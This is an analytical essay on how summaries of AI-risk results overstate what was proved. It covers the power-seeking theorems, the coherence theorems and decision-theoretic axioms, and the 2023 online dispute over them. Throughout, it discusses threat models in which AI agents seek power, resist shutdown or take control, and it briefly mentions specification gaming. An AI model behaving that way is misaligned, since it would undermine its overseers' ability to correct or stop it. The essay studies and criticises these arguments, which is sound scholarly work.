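# Verbal summaries of AI risk theorems that overstate what was proved

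## Theorems, their conditions and their verbal summaries

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in certain idealized decision problems, and for most ways of assigning scores, the highest-scoring course of action keeps options open and avoids shutdown. "Mathematicians have proved that advanced AI will seek power" is a different and much larger claim, and Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove it.

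Arguments about the dangers of AI rely on a few formal results. The most cited are the coherence theorems, which concern agents with consistent preferences, and the power-seeking theorems, which include those in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). Most people who hear of these theorems hear only a summary of a sentence or two in ordinary English, so what they think has been proved depends on how that summary is worded.

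### What a proof certifies

A theorem is a statement that if certain conditions hold, then a conclusion follows. (Mathematicians also call the conditions hypotheses, though elsewhere a hypothesis is a guess.) For example, "If a whole number is even, then half of it is a whole number" is a small theorem, but it can't be used to work out whether the number of chairs in a given room is even. A proof establishes that there is no case in which the conditions hold and the conclusion fails. Whether the conditions hold anywhere outside mathematics has to be checked separately.

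A result from the first weeks of university analysis shows why a theorem's conditions matter. An infinite sequence of numbers is bounded if all its terms lie between two fixed numbers. It converges if its terms eventually stay as close as we like to a single value, called the limit. The theorem is that every bounded sequence that never decreases converges. For example, the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on meets both conditions, and its limit is 1.

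The proof uses both conditions. Because the sequence is bounded, there is a smallest number L that no term exceeds. Some term must lie above L minus a thousandth, since otherwise L would not be the smallest such number. The sequence never falls and never exceeds L, so every later term also lies within a thousandth of L. The same reasoning works for any other distance, however small, so the sequence converges to L.

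Shortening the theorem to "every bounded sequence converges" makes it false. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on is a counterexample, because its terms stay between −1 and 1 but never approach a single value. The proof fails at the step that relies on the sequence never falling. Some sequences that don't meet this condition still converge. For example, 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on rises and falls forever but converges to 0. So when a condition fails, the theorem doesn't show whether the conclusion is true or false.

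The word "number" contains one more condition. If only fractions count as numbers, the sequence 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on through the digits of pi is bounded and never decreases, but it has no limit because pi is not a fraction. Conditions inside definitions are the easiest to leave out. In the work of Turner and colleagues, the phrase "Markov decision process" (the standard model of step-by-step decisions) limits everything after it to a finite list of states and an agent that can tell which state it is in.

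### Summaries and bridging claims

A verbal summary states in ordinary language what a theorem shows. It is an overstatement if it goes beyond what follows from the theorem under its conditions. Overstatement differs from mathematical error because the theorem itself can be correct. When a supposed theorem is false, mathematicians have to find the mistake in its proof, but checking the proof of a correct theorem will not reveal that its summary is overstated.

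Authors can speculate beyond their proofs without overstating them if they label the speculation. Turner and colleagues write "we conjecture" when they suggest that optimal policies which give the distant future nearly full weight will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. A later writer who cites the paper for this claim without saying it is a conjecture overstates what was proved.

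Every summary leaves something out, and many omissions are harmless. A lecturer who tells first-year students that bounded increasing sequences converge may not mention that the result is about real numbers, but the students have never worked with anything else. The same sentence could mislead a programmer whose software stores only fractions. An omission matters if learning of the missing condition would give the audience reason to doubt that the conclusion applies to the case they care about. This depends on the audience, and some cases will be borderline.

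Applying a theorem to the world requires a bridging claim, an unproved claim that the theorem's conditions and defined terms fit some real system. For example, the theorem above implies that the world record in the high jump, noted at the end of each year, converges if three bridging claims hold. The first, that the record never goes down, is nearly true by definition, though officials occasionally annul a record. The second, that the record is bounded, rests on physiology. The third, that people will go on jumping forever, is easy to miss. It is needed because the theorem concerns infinite sequences.

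Bridging claims about AI are much less secure than the one about legs. Turner and colleagues state theirs openly. They treat an optimal policy as a reasonable formal stand-in for a "highly intelligent agent", and they leave the extension to policies that real systems learn for future work. Alexander Turner, the lead author, later came to doubt a bridging claim of this kind. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the same line of results, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.) He objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of the role of reward in training, but he did not withdraw any of the theorems.

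### The vocabulary of the AI theorems

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that acts in ways it believes will serve those goals. A language model that only answers questions is barely an agent. It becomes much more like one when software lets it draw up a plan and then carries the plan out. In a theorem, however, an agent is usually just a rule that picks an option wherever there is a choice.

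To calculate an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome, a number for how much the agent values it, by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. A 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 10, with an outcome worth 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 6 and beats a certain outcome worth 5. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory* describes, one should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices an observer can represent as always picking that option. Tarsney assumes that his agents are expected utility maximizers and concedes that the assumption is substantive. It concerns how an agent pursues its goals, not what they are, so a maximizer may care about paperclips or about world peace.

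Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a score. The score comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of an environment, for instance 1 to the state in which the parcel is on the doorstep and 0 to all others. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one that collects the highest possible total reward under a given reward function. Later rewards usually count for less in the total. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A policy that falls short of the highest total by any amount is not optimal. Turner and colleagues note that in complex environments even policies that outperform people are rarely optimal.

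Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. For example, a robot cannot fetch coffee or do almost any other errand if it is switched off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove a version of the thesis.

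### Five forms of overstatement

Five kinds of change turn a correct statement of a theorem into an overstated one. The examples here are invented.

| Change | Theorem | Overstated summary |
|---|---|---|
| A condition drops out | If the map is accurate, the planner finds the shortest route. | The planner finds the shortest route. |
| A defined word takes on its everyday sense | The controller is "safe": it never enters a state on list L. | The controller is safe. |
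| The quantifier changes | No checker gives the right answer for all programs. | No checker gives the right answer for this program. |
| A worst-case result passes for the typical one | On the hardest timetable, the scheduler needs a century. | The scheduler needs a century. |
| "Can be described as" becomes "is" | The thermostat can be described as maximizing a score. | The thermostat is trying to maximize a score. |

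Anyone who looks up the theorem can catch a dropped condition. Problems with defined terms are harder to spot, because a summary can repeat the theorem word for word and still mislead. The usual example is "power". Turner and colleagues use POWER, in capitals, to mean roughly how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Thorstad observes that an agent may seek power in that sense to save the whales. Most readers who see the word in a sentence about AI will think of power over people.

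The "most" in the power-seeking theorems counts relabellings of a reward function, not AI systems that people will build. Suppose a reward function gives the numbers 3, 2 and 1 to three rooms. A relabelling keeps the numbers but changes which room gets which, so there are six arrangements. Turner and colleagues count a comparison as true for "most" if, for every starting reward function, at least as many relabellings favour the comparison as favour its reverse, so an exact tie is enough. They count each relabelling equally, but remark in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

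Computer scientists prove worst-case results because a guarantee that covers every input must hold for the hardest one. Finding a name in an unsorted list of a million may take a million checks. On average it takes about half that, and if the names people ask for are near the top, it takes very few.

Replacing "can be described as" with "is" matters most for the coherence theorems, because several results called coherence theorems are representation theorems, which conclude that a suitable utility function exists. Someone who always picks tea over water and water over coffee can be described as maximizing a score of 3 for tea, 2 for water and 1 for coffee. Scores of 90, 7 and 1 describe the same choices equally well, and neither set of numbers need be in the drinker's head. Philosophers dispute how much more such theorems establish. Buchak notes in *Decision Theory* that the theorems' components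 and their bearing on rationality can be interpreted in various ways. Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Rejecting Representationalism*, arguing that representation theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rule of maximizing expected utility.

A passage in *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, opens with "theoretical work establishes" and then states that convergent instrumental goals appear in advanced systems regardless of their final objectives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a weaker claim in 2012: he limited the thesis to "a wide range of final goals" and described the pursuit of the convergent ones as only "likely". The passage also has softer wording, and its one sentence about Turner and colleagues' theorem is accurate and includes the theorem's condition. But the opening phrase applies "establishes" to informal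 arguments as well as to this proved result.

### Why proofs carry special authority

The central prediction in many arguments about AI risk is that systems much more capable than people would take control from them. Nobody can test this directly without building such a system and letting it act, but researchers do test smaller, related predictions. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want, and growing evidence that learned goals carry over wrongly to new situations. The review found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking in the systems it covered. *Institutional AI* attributes this to the systems' lack of sophistication rather than to a fault in the theory. That may well be right, but on this explanation, not finding a clear case doesn't count against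 the theory, so support for it has to come more from reasoning.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opposing views of AI risk down into their premises. It attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen the view that claims without testable hypotheses are speculation and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. A theorem does not meet that demand by itself, though it can appear to, because "proof" here means evidence. A mathematical proof is not evidence that any particular machine meets the theorem's conditions.

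Thorstad thinks theorists turned to power-seeking theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. Turner and colleagues describe their aim more neutrally, as clarifying a dispute between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and others who attribute that expectation to treating machines as people. Both accounts can be true. A proof is useful in such a dispute because anyone with the training can check it, and if it is correct, it stays correct when the next model comes out. But only the conditional has these advantages, and much of the original disagreement was about the bridging claim.

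Tarsney believes the idea that power is useful for most goals is right in an important way. But he thinks the existing power-seeking theorems can give it only limited support, because they assume a particular kind of goal (in most of them, a discounted sum of rewards) and particular kinds of environment. He therefore proved his own results under more general conditions, which still include expected utility maximization.

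## What the so-called coherence theorems prove

Several writers on AI risk, including Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have cited "coherence theorems" to support the claim that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximizes expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) The term usually covers six results or families of results, most from mid-twentieth-century economics and statistics. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that none of them amounts to this claim. The theorems as stated support his argument, although one of them, Wald's complete class theorem, comes close to the claim.

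### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit the expected utility rule. Their agent compares lotteries, each of which yields outcomes from a finite list with known probabilities. In the notation below, X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. If Y ≽ X holds too, the agent is indifferent (X ~ Y). If it doesn't, the agent strictly prefers X (X ≻ Y). The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise gives Z. The theorem's conditions include four axioms about preferences:

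- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y for some p from 0 to 1.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the comparison unchanged. For every Z and every p above 0 and up to 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

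The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as high as that of Y. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The set-up also requires the agent to have preferences over every mixture of the lotteries, and to treat a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

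An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* shows where the numbers come from. A traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Let Cardiff have a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. Continuity implies that some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. Independence implies that replacing Bangkok with this gamble in any larger lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is therefore as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery is likewise as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility.

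The converse is easier to prove. One of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, so anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility has complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences is therefore not an expected utility maximizer.

Many people break Independence. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, a hat holds a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure $2,400 the first time and the chance at $2,500 the second time. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so Independence requires choosing the same way both times. The theorem implies that no utility function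 fits these people's preferences, but not that they will lose any money.

### Completeness and preferential gaps

Whether an agent's preferences are automatically complete depends on what preferences are. On a view popular among economists, preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, so they are complete because an agent that has to choose will choose something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. On that view, an agent may have no judgment about how two options compare. The entry's example is whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty.

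An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preferential gap, which means that it finds neither option at least as good as the other. A preferential gap violates Completeness. Thornley tells the two cases apart by improving one option slightly. Suppose that an agent has no preference between two pots of ten dollars. If a dollar is added to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot, so it was indifferent. Now suppose that the agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may well leave the agent still without a preference, in which case it has a preferential gap.

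No utility function can represent this gap. It would have to assign the egg and the album the same number, because the agent prefers neither. The egg plus a dollar would need a higher number than the egg, and therefore than the album. That would mean the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the album, which it doesn't.

Decision theorists can still describe such an agent precisely, for instance with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks the first higher. Some functions rank the egg well above the album and others rank it well below, but all rank the egg plus a dollar above the egg. Many decision theorists don't regard gaps in preferences as irrational. Most of these theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, ask only that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other requirements.

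### Savage, Bolker and Jeffrey

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with probabilities attached. A mountaineer deciding whether to set out for a summit has only beliefs about the weather. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover such beliefs, as well as utilities, from preferences. The options in Savage's theory are acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable walk to rain and a pleasant one to dry weather. There are six axioms:

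- P1: preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the comparison between them.
- P3: the agent ranks outcomes in the same way whichever state is actual.
- P4: which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.
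- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in just one of them, however drastically, leaves the preference as it was.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all six of Savage's axioms, then there is exactly one probability function that, together with a utility function, represents the agent as maximizing expected utility. (Infinite sets of outcomes require a seventh axiom.) The sixth axiom, P6, is more a condition on how rich the agent's world is than on how rational the agent is. An agent that considers a single coin toss, and so has only two states, can maximize expected utility and still violate P6. Violating one of Savage's axioms therefore doesn't prove that an agent fails to maximize expected utility.

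The definition of an act also requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including some that make no sense. If one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, some act must produce that outcome on a cold day. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* treats this as a tension inside the theory, because P3 is plausible only when outcome descriptions include details such as the weather.

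Jeffrey's theory avoids impossible acts by making propositions, such as "it rains", the objects of both belief and preference. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, each weighted by its probability given that the proposition is true. In symbols, Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p). In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that suitable desirabilities and probabilities exist if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and meet two further axioms. The first, Averaging, requires that if p and q exclude each other, "p or q" is neither better than both nor worse than both. The second, Impartiality, ensures, roughly, that a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally probable gives the same answer whatever third proposition the test uses. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it". Each proposition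 must also divide into finer ones without end.

Bolker's theorem determines much less about an agent's probabilities than Savage's does. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two propositions is more probable. So an observer may be unable to infer a single set of beliefs from an agent's preferences, even if the agent meets every condition of the theorem.

### Dutch books and Cox's theorem

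The Dutch book results concern degrees of belief, and they do involve loss. The axioms of probability require that degrees of belief lie between 0 and 1, that a logical truth have degree 1, and that the degrees of two claims that exclude each other add up to the degree of "one or the other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. If this person is willing to pay 51 cents for a one-dollar bet on each, a bookmaker can sell them both bets for $1.02. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the person loses two cents whether or not the claim is true.

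The general theorem is about betting quotients. An agent's quotient for a claim is the price, as a share of the stake, at which it will take either side of a bet on the claim. If the quotients violate the axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss. Neither theorem includes Completeness as an axiom, but both assume that every claim has a quotient. Someone has no quotient for a claim if they would buy a one-dollar bet on it for 40 cents or less, sell the bet for 60 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

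The "sure loss" happens only if someone places the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the agent can refuse to bet, and that a generous bookmaker could take the other side of each bet and hand the agent a sure gain. Beliefs also don't appear in the theorem, so applying it to them requires the added assumption that an agent's degrees of belief match the bets it finds acceptable. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that arguments from representation theorems also need an assumption of this kind.

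The basic result also does not show how beliefs should change. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing in 1967 that an agent can revise its beliefs in an unorthodox way and still be safe from any Dutch book based on the new beliefs, as long as they also obey the axioms. Arguments for the standard rule of updating on evidence need extra assumptions about bets made at different times.

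In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox derived the axioms of probability without using bets. He assumed that the plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that different ways of calculating the same plausibility agree. He concluded that plausibilities are probabilities, possibly on a different scale. For example, an agent that works with the squares of probabilities would give heads and tails a plausibility of 0.25 each, and taking square roots would restore the usual 0.5. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that a valid proof needs mathematical assumptions beyond Cox's original conditions. The theorem does not involve losses or preferences, but it does assume something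 like completeness for beliefs, because plausibilities are real numbers and any two real numbers can be compared.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald studied procedures for acting on data when the true state of the world is unknown. Each action has a numerical loss in each state. A procedure's risk in a state is its average loss there over the possible observations. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. A Bayes procedure minimizes average risk for some prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to the states.

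Suppose a farmer must decide whether to cover a crop without knowing if there will be frost. The loss from covering it is 0 in a frost and 4 on a warm night, the loss from leaving it bare is 4 in a frost and 0 on a warm night, and the loss from covering it badly is 3 either way. Neither of the first two options dominates the third, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because its expected loss is 2 in both states. The third option is also not Bayes, because whatever probability the farmer gives to frost, at least one of the first two options has an expected loss of 2 or less.

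*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the general result for finitely many states and finite losses: every admissible procedure is Bayes, and every procedure that is Bayes for a prior giving each state positive probability is admissible. Without that condition on the prior, a Bayes procedure can be inadmissible. For example, a farmer who is certain of frost gives a warm night zero probability, and so could pick a cover that costs 5 on a warm night over an otherwise equal one that costs 4.

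With infinitely many states the two properties come apart. The sample average is an admissible estimate of the centre of a bell curve of known width, with squared error as the loss, but no prior makes it Bayes. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that for every procedure outside the Bayes class there is one inside it with at most the same risk in every state. This allows a tie, so it doesn't imply that every non-Bayes procedure is dominated. Wald described the conditions of this result as "weak". *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) describes those of Wald's complete class theorems as strong assumptions about compactness and continuity. (Compactness is a mathematical property that rules out, among other things, states running off to infinity.)

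The "complete" in the theorem's name describes a class of procedures and means that nobody needs to look outside it. The theorem also assumes complete preferences, which is a separate property. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald first assumes that, in any given state, one of two decisions is preferable or neither is. "Neither" by itself could include a preferential gap, but the numerical losses rule gaps out, because two decisions with equal losses are equally good. Since risk is average loss, the theorem also assumes that the agent compares options by average loss wherever it knows the probabilities, and to this the theorem adds a prior over the states.

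### Representation and penalty

| Result | Does it mention loss or dominated strategies? | Does it constrain beliefs or preferences? | Does it assume completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | No | Preferences over lotteries | Yes, as an axiom |
| Savage | No | Preferences over acts, which fix the beliefs | Yes, in P1 |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | No | Preferences over propositions, which partly fix the beliefs | Yes, as an axiom |
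| Dutch book | Yes, a sure loss | Beliefs, if they match betting quotients | Not for preferences in general, but every claim has one quotient |
| Cox | No | Beliefs | Only for beliefs, which are real numbers |
| Complete class | Yes, dominated procedures | Preferences over procedures, with the losses given | Yes, through the numerical losses |

The three results that derive a utility function from preferences contain no penalty for an agent that lacks a utility function. The two that contain a penalty start from amounts of money or numerical losses, so they don't show that an agent must have one.

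The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximizing the expected value of a utility function. An agent that violates Independence, one of the axioms, therefore has no such utility function. The theorem doesn't show that this makes the agent worse off, just as proving that a triangle has two equal sides if and only if it has two equal angles doesn't show that other triangles are defective. To get from the theorem to the claim about dominated strategies, one would have to show that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to them.

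Money-pump arguments are meant to do this, axiom by axiom. The oldest kind targets cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a racing bicycle to a touring bicycle because it is faster, the touring bicycle to a folding one because it is more comfortable, and the folding bicycle to the racing one because it fits in the hall. The agent would pay a cent to act on any of these preferences. It owns the racing bicycle and has a dollar.

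A dealer offers the agent the folding bicycle for the racer plus one cent, then the touring bicycle for the folding one plus a cent, and finally the racer for the touring bicycle plus a cent. The agent accepts each offer in turn and ends up with the racer again and 97 cents. Each trade was an improvement by its own preferences, yet it would have been better off refusing all three. After 33 rounds, it has the racer and one cent.

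The pump depends on how the agent trades as well as on what it prefers. If the agent knows that there will be only three offers and that the first refusal ends them, it can see that it would accept the third. Accepting the second would therefore leave it with the racer and three cents poorer. It prefers to keep the folding bicycle, so it accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid one cent for a bicycle it prefers to the racer. Philosophers, including Johan Gustafsson, have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that plan ahead.

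Ruling out cycles of strict preference also doesn't establish Transitivity. Someone may be indifferent between any two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, but prefer the unsweetened cup to one with a thousand grains. These preferences violate Transitivity but contain no strict cycle, and a dealer who charges for every swap can't exploit them. The money pump in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* covers such cases by assuming that an agent will also make free swaps for anything it finds at least as good as what it has. An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album finds neither at least as good as the other, so the assumption doesn't imply that it will swap them.

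## The 2023 dispute over coherence theorems

A dealer who wants to exploit an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album has to rely on swaps that the agent may accept but need not. In 2023 a long argument began over whether that is enough. It took place mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many people who work on AI risk publish. Elliott Thornley, who posts there as EJT, started it in February with *There are no coherence theorems*. He reconstructed an argument that he had found in papers and posts going back about fifteen years:

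1. There are theorems to the effect that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless an observer can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So an observer will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

Writers who accept the conclusion usually add that such agents will tend to gather resources and resist being shut down. Thornley argues that step 1 is false.

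Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro offered a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so mistook the absence of cycles for Transitivity. Omohundro also described part of his derivation as a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by Green. But Green claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence, and assumed every other axiom.

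### The money pump for Completeness

If step 1 isn't a theorem, money pumps might still support it. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for Completeness in 1997. Let A be the Fabergé egg plus a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the wedding album. The agent owns A, prefers A to A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It knows in advance that a dealer will offer to trade it B for A and then, if it accepts, A− for B.

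The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept the first offer. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg alone when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

Its preferences don't make it accept both trades, however. The owner of the racing bicycle wanted every trade, while this agent merely has no objection to either. Thornley proposes that the agent protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, the agent will then refuse A− and keep the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

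Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do at each later stage. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between C and D. It will move on only if at least one of them is no worse than A. If it moves on and C is worse than A, the policy requires it to choose D. This would go against its preferences only if D were worse than C. But then D would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would not have moved on.

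One commenter found a case in which the policy leads to a bad choice. An agent prefers a raffle ticket to $50, so it turns down the money, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers $49 for the worthless ticket. Under the policy, the agent has to refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since the earlier choice.

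### Gustafsson's defence of Completeness

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that preferential gaps are irrational even though the agent can avoid the loss. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent has swapped A for B, it can no longer get A, so taking A− instead of B is not irrational. Yet the two swaps together are irrational, since they leave the agent worse off than it could have been. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice. The first swap must therefore be irrational, and a rational agent has to keep A rather than face a choice between A− and B. He uses this requirement to build another pump, in which an agent with gaps has no permissible way to avoid the loss.

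Thornley replies that Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. The prediction holds only if advanced agents will in fact ignore options they can no longer reach. An agent that follows Thornley's policy doesn't ignore them, with good reason, because remembering what it turned down protects it from loss. This reply seems right about the prediction, but it doesn't refute Gustafsson, since an agent could be irrational by his standard without ever losing money. However, Gustafsson's money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness, as he notes, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

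Another commenter objected to the requirement itself. Suppose you have no preference between apples and bananas, even when the banana is slightly bruised. You can take a good banana now, or wait and choose between an apple and a bruised banana. Under Gustafsson's requirement, you must take the good banana, because otherwise you might end up with the bruised one. But you could wait and then take the apple. The commenter suspected that the requirement seems plausible only because people mistake a preferential gap for indifference. If you were exactly indifferent between the apple and the good banana, a small risk of ending up with the bruised one would be reason enough to take the good one.

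One weak point in Thornley's own argument is the assumption that the agent knows what offers are coming. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It picks C over A, pays a cent to swap C for B, and pays another to swap B for A. It ends up with A but is two cents poorer than if it had picked A at the start, as it would have done had it foreseen the offers. Thornley wrote in the discussion that he had become less convinced that foresight was a reasonable assumption for predicting what advanced AI will do, and that there might be reason to expect such agents to have transitive preferences after all. He also pointed out that ignorance can hurt agents with complete preferences too, since any agent that passes up A because it wrongly expects something better will regret it.

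### Shah's theorem and the trouble with English

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that coherence theorems do exist, and proved one. For worlds x and y in a finite set of possible worlds, let P(x, y) be the amount the agent would pay to move from x to y, negative if it would demand payment. Suppose that nobody can money-pump the agent, meaning that its payments over a chain of moves that returns to the starting world never add up to more than zero. Then for any worlds x, y and z, if P(x, y) > 0 and P(y, z) > 0, then P(z, x) < 0.

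The proof takes two lines. If P(z, x) were zero or more, then P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) would be greater than zero, so going from x to y to z and back to x would be a money pump, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, an agent that would pay $2 to move from Leeds to York and $1 to move from York to Hull must demand money to go from Hull to Leeds. (It must in fact demand at least $3, or the round trip would still cost it something.)

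Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but said that it only rules out cycles, whereas step 1 of the coherence argument requires a utility function. For example, an agent that demands $5 to move between any two worlds, in either direction, can't be money-pumped, because every round trip earns it money. But no assignment of dollar values to the worlds produces those prices, because if moving from one world to another were a loss of $5, moving back would be a gain of $5.

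Shah objected more broadly that "converting math into English is a tricky business", because many of a theorem's conditions are in its notation. His own theorem, for example, assumes that P has a value for every pair of worlds and doesn't change over time. He thought it unreasonable to criticize an English sentence just for omitting conditions, but reasonable if an omitted condition limits where the theorem applies and readers may not accept it. Thornley agreed in general but thought this case was easy. He said that anyone who had the complete class theorem in mind could have written that if an agent has complete, transitive preferences and doesn't pursue dominated strategies, then an observer can represent it as maximizing expected utility.

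Shah and Thornley both thought that sentence fairly described a theorem. Shah also granted that there are no coherence theorems as Thornley defined them, though he found the definition odd. By the end they agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about whether other writers had made a serious error.

Even the sentence they agreed on overstates what was proved, because it omits Wald's condition that the agent compares options by average loss. Someone who chooses as many people do in Allais's problem can have complete and transitive preferences and still violate that condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. To account for such people, the sentence would have to include Independence as a condition, or someone would have to supply a money-pump argument for it.

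### Whether the definition was fair

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Thornley's title "just straightforwardly wrong". He uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent which follows certain principles will have a certain property, so he counts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as one. He compared the title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting. He also doubted that most of the writers Thornley quotes believe anything as strong as step 1. A very powerful AI could violate the axioms only in some trivial matter that never comes up, and that would hardly affect the case for worrying about it.

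Thornley replied that the label doesn't matter, because on the loose definition coherence theorems exist but step 1 is still false. He also said that he was denying a weaker claim than Habryka supposed, namely that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in some situation, however unlikely.

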